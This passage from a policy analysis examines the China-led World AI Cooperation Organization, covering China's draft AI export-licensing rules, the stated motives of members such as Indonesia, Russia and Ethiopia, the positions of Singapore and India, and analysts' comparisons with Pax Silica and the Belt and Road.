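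If WAICO opens markets, the companies that gain most will probably be those selling things customers can't copy, such as cloud services, chips and installation. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it could gain more than Moonshot. Browne's claim that China wants to lock countries in also has some support when applied to these products. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". DoorDash's experience suggests that models alone do little to lock customers in. It estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

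### Has China restricted foreign downloads?

By early December 2026 China had not banned foreigners from downloading its models, but it had drafted export rules that would give it more control over future models.

Chatham House warned in August that limits on downloads would make Chinese models less appealing. Reuters had reported in July, in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin they had faced no government pressure to close their models, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

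The draft rules, which China's commerce and science ministries announced on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Companies can export a restricted technology only with a licence. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restrictions could cover models with two trillion parameters or more, a threshold that both K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed.

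The effect on foreign users would depend on how they get a restricted model. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as Xinhua reported it.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Downloads weights from a new open-source release | The developer gets an automatic licence, almost at once |
| Uses the model through a website, app or API | No control |
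| Uses a copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | The company can get an automatic licence |
| Has the company install a closed model on the user's own servers | The company needs an export licence |

Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both done so by 23 October, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. The October announcement requires only registration for now, although AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called the registrations state approval.

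China grants licences for open releases automatically, which suggests that it still wants its models to spread. But because these releases require a licence, officials could later delay or refuse licences, which would keep K3's successors in China.

### What WAICO could add

In October, the ministry described the first practical advantage of WAICO membership to emerge from these rules. According to Xinhua, it promised "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint work on rules.

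Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to run a large closed Chinese model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. Under the draft, the supplier would need an export licence. Kenya has signed WAICO's agreement, so the supplier might get the licence faster than it would for Uganda, which is not among the known signatories. The advantage would be much smaller for open models, which qualify for automatic licences anyway.

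The promise is vague and may not cover ordinary sales. Because it comes from the Chinese government rather than WAICO, China would decide which exports qualify and could favour one member over another without asking the Council. If the advantage proved valuable, China would gain some influence over members that the founding agreement does not give it.

The draft rules also complicate Blablová's suggestion that China might look like a more predictable supplier than the United States. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models and later lifted the restrictions. Four months later China proposed controls of its own. A country choosing between the two suppliers now has to allow for sudden policy changes by either one.

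WAICO could add more by helping members get the computing power to run models they can already download. The UN is working on the same problem. According to Graylin and colleagues, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in July that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing.

Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to be a rival institution that sets standards and creates dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding, but that in practice it would complement the UN's work. He therefore recommends that outsiders seek observer status, help write the testing standards and connect WAICO's programmes to the proposed UN fund. He thinks a boycott would leave China to run the AI training and support that developing countries want.

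## What members and Asian analysts say WAICO is for

Graylin's advice assumes that developing countries want what China is offering. Several of their governments have said they do, but the reasons they give in public are only partial evidence of their motives, because a minister who signed mainly to please Beijing would be unlikely to say so. Governments' actions around the time of the signing are often better evidence.

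### Indonesia wants investment and influence

At a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony, President Prabowo Subianto gave the instruction for Indonesia to sign, according to Antara, the state news agency. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating economics minister who signed for Indonesia, said he wanted the country to be "a principal actor, instead of a mere market" in the digital economy. Antara's *RI to participate in China's initiative AI cooperation WAICO* reports that the government also expected membership to attract investment in high-tech industry.

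Indonesia wants technology transfer too, in which a foreign supplier shares enough know-how for the buyer to make or adapt the product itself. This was an aim of Airlangga's four-day trip to China rather than of WAICO specifically. He planned to meet TikTok's developer, ByteDance; the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics; and the telecoms company FiberHome. In August the two governments agreed to set up a working group whose subjects include technology transfers, according to Antara's *Indonesia, China agree to deepen digital and AI cooperation* (2026).

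Indonesia could have arranged both the meetings and the working group without WAICO. This supports Blablová's view that WAICO is mostly a container for China's work with individual countries. Indonesia may also have signed to please Beijing, whatever it thought of WAICO, since Chinese companies invested $7.5 billion in the country in 2025.

Airlangga also valued joining early. In Antara's *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026), he describes founding membership as a chance to help decide WAICO's policy and structure. Indonesia had an early chance to do so the day after the signing, when its deputy digital minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, was due to attend an informal preparatory session. It could still lose the advantage of joining early if it ratifies late.

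China had set a deadline for becoming a founder, which Airlangga gave as 30 July, according to Antara's *Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development* (2026). The eight later signatures whose dates are known came on 30 and 31 July, so those governments probably hurried to become founders. The deadline may also explain why the number of founding members stopped at 38, so the pause in new signatures is weaker evidence that interest had faded.

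One Indonesian statement supports Milev's and Caster's argument that WAICO can influence national rules without formal authority. Angga said that taking part would help align Indonesia's AI governance with international best practices, according to Antara's *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership* (2026). He didn't say which practices he meant. Entrepreneur's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* notes that joining does not immediately change what companies in Indonesia must do. That depends more on two presidential regulations the government has yet to finalise. If either regulation borrowed a definition or a test from WAICO, that would be much better evidence of WAICO's influence than Angga's statement.

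Indonesian officials have also overstated WAICO's connection to the UN. Airlangga said it was established within the UN framework, but the founding agreement describes an independent organisation. Guterres's presence in Shanghai makes the mistake understandable, and a UN connection would make membership easier to defend in Indonesia.

### No necessary conflict with Pax Silica

The day after signing, Airlangga said WAICO and Pax Silica were "not necessarily at odds" because they had different priorities. He said Indonesia remained involved in Pax Silica, though Antara's *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) notes that the country had not joined.

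His position makes economic sense. Indonesia is the world's largest producer of nickel, so it could sell minerals to Pax Silica countries while its officials took Chinese training courses. It had also signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026, in which it promised not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes on American companies and to facilitate digital trade, including cross-border data flows.

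This commitment is relevant to Caster's worry that WAICO will spread China's idea of cyber sovereignty. A government that fully adopted the idea might require companies to keep most data inside the country, which Indonesia would find hard to reconcile with its promise to Washington. Indonesia could still copy Chinese rules on other subjects, such as what chatbots may say.

### Russia, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia

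Russia's stated reasons are much more general. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the Russian government's newspaper, says that WAICO should promote cooperation on high technology and prevent digital inequality, which the race to develop AI could make worse. (It names the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, as the Russian signer, whereas China's foreign ministry names Oreshkin.)

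Russia has large AI developers of its own, including Sber and Yandex, so digital inequality doesn't fully explain why it joined. These companies might hope to find foreign customers through WAICO's matching platform. Western sanctions also limit Russia's access to advanced chips, which makes China a more important partner. Kazakov reports that Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Her remark suggests that relations with China matter at least as much to Russia as the needs of poorer countries.

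Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). Antara's 18 July list of Pax Silica members omits it, so Kazakhstan may have joined between then and IANS's 7 August report, or the list may have been incomplete. There is no detailed official explanation of its motives, so they can only be inferred. It borders both China and Russia, and has tried since independence to avoid relying on either. Belonging to both groupings would give it American buyers for its minerals and Chinese help with using AI.

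Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that joining WAICO reflected the country's growing commitment to AI and strengthened its global partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). Ethiopia sent a minister, Belete Molla, which suggests some real interest. But the ministry's explanation would fit almost any technology agreement. In its statement, the ministry named no course, product or rule that it expects from WAICO, so the statement neither supports nor weakens any of the Western assessments.

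### Singapore and India

Singapore has been invited to join WAICO. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 9 September that it would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China and other international AI initiatives. It also said ASEAN had no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica.

In its answer, the ministry treated membership as a practical question. Singapore would look at an initiative's aims, where interests overlap, and how it complements existing arrangements, which include a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. The minister thought comparing individual initiatives one to one was less meaningful.

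China invited Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American grouping. Beijing therefore doesn't seem to treat that membership as a disqualification, which is evidence against describing WAICO as a closed rival bloc. China also risked little by inviting Singapore, whose signature would be a diplomatic success for Beijing. It would also partly provide the broader membership that Schaefer said she wanted to see.

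China counted 38 founding members in November, the same as in August, so Singapore probably had not joined by then, though a later entrant might not appear in that count. Singapore can also wait to join, because it already uses Qwen and needs basic training much less than Laos does.

India joined Pax Silica but has stayed out of WAICO. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* suggests that tensions with China made India wary of joining a Beijing-led body for strategic reasons, even though membership would have given it a seat in the discussions. This is the magazine's interpretation, not an official explanation.

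India hasn't joined WAICO, but it is the second-largest shareholder in the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so Chinese leadership alone can't explain its absence. Relations with China became much worse after a deadly border clash in 2020, and India responded by banning TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It may therefore be warier of Chinese technology than of Chinese finance. India also wants to speak for developing countries on AI, and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026.

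Some Indian criticism of WAICO closely resembles Western criticism. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University told Outlook Business that WAICO offers quick access to technology without Western regulatory demands, but also gives China's cyber sovereignty an institutional form. He warned that "debtor nations" could face "algorithmic lock-in", and urged members to demand real technology transfer, open weights and control of their data. His warning applies more to countries that borrow to build Chinese data centres than to those that only send officials on courses.

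### Cheaper adoption and a new Belt and Road

Hao Nan, a contributor to Singapore's *Business Times*, argues in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* (Hao, 2026) that WAICO could lower some of the costs of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards, stronger institutions and wider access to technology.

Compatible standards could save companies a lot of money. If a medical-software company in Jakarta had to pay $50,000 for a safety test in each of ASEAN's eleven countries, selling its product in all of them would require $550,000 in testing. If the seven ASEAN members that have signed WAICO's agreement accepted one another's results, the company would need one test for those seven and four for the rest, for a total of $250,000. WAICO cannot order members to recognise each other's tests, so the saving depends on whether governments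 agree to do so.

Hao Nan also thinks that ASEAN countries' different choices reflect their development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships, not a clear split between camps. Vietnam signed two days after the article appeared on 29 July. But the choices follow existing alignments to some extent. Antara's July list of Pax Silica members includes two ASEAN countries, Singapore and the Philippines, and neither is known to have signed WAICO's agreement.

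Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations at Shanghai International Studies University and may be a different person despite the similar name, focuses more on what China gains. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, he compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has financed and built ports, railways, power plants and telecoms networks abroad. He expects developing countries' links with China to deepen as they adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and standards. AI cooperation could then become a "more knowledge-intensive phase of the Belt and Road".

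He thinks WAICO could give Chinese companies a head start in new markets by bringing them customers, institutional partners and practical uses for their products. He thinks it could also turn separate commercial projects into a stable network that combines technology, training, finance and governance. Because he is an academic in Shanghai, his agreement with Blablová about WAICO's commercial purpose makes her view harder to dismiss as Western suspicion.

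The Belt and Road comparison fits data centres better than downloaded models, which create no debt. Shinan Hao similarly says the comparison applies particularly if open-source cooperation requires new infrastructure. It probably would in Indonesia, where Airlangga said advanced AI needed more data centres. But WAICO has announced no lending, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, most likely Chinese banks and companies.

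Unlike Browne, Shinan Hao expects ASEAN countries to benefit from competition between suppliers without having to rely on one bloc. But he sees a danger that Western governments will interpret China's role as an attempt to export its standards, and that developing countries will come under pressure to choose sides. His prediction is reasonable for countries that can still switch suppliers, but less convincing for a ministry that already keeps its records on one company's cloud.

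### Xue Lan's reply to the charge of imposing values

Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Eco-Business that the idea of China using technical assistance to impose its values on others was "really a far-fetched fantasy". Xue said that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine and that its training could bring real benefits. Xue is well informed but not a detached observer, having chaired a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance.

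The reply rebuts the strongest version of the charge, because China has no legal means of imposing values through WAICO and a course on preparing farm data would probably carry few political ideas.

Caster's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require China to impose anything. He thinks officials could come to see Chinese practice as normal through repeated contact. Zhang Huibin, the law professor in Chongqing, openly hopes that Chinese technology will spread Chinese rules. His hope doesn't prove that the government has such a plan, but it does make "fantasy" too strong a word. A published syllabus for the 5,000 training places would help to settle the question.

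Xue also said that China would welcome American help with training developing countries. China risks little by making this offer while the Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI. But the offer has some basis, since Washington supported China's UN resolution on AI capacity building in 2024.

### Managing several dependencies

In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, published in the Turkish newspaper *Daily Sabah*, Gloria Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that states will not choose a side. She describes AI power as managing dependencies at every level of the technology, from critical minerals to legal norms. She thinks WAICO and Pax Silica recruit from different levels of one supply chain, not from rival ideological camps.

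Her argument fits the behaviour of Indonesia well, which has trade commitments to Washington and a working group with Beijing, and is a founding member of WAICO. Kazakhstan's double membership and Singapore's willingness to consider WAICO also support it.

The supply chain explains less about who joined which grouping, where security clearly matters even if ideology doesn't. Indonesia and the Philippines are the two largest producers of nickel ore, yet Indonesia signed up to WAICO and the Philippines joined Pax Silica. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and a maritime dispute with China. None of the thirteen countries that Antara listed as America's partners in Pax Silica is a known WAICO signatory, and eight of them have defence treaties with Washington.

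Whether states can keep avoiding a choice depends partly on Washington. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports an American warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but says neither grouping is a settled bloc yet. The State Department had not sent its draft letter when The Next Web reported on it. An ultimatum would be hardest on countries that combine American and Chinese technology in the same system. If Indonesia ran Chinese models on American chips, for example, Washington could refuse to sell it more chips unless it left WAICO.
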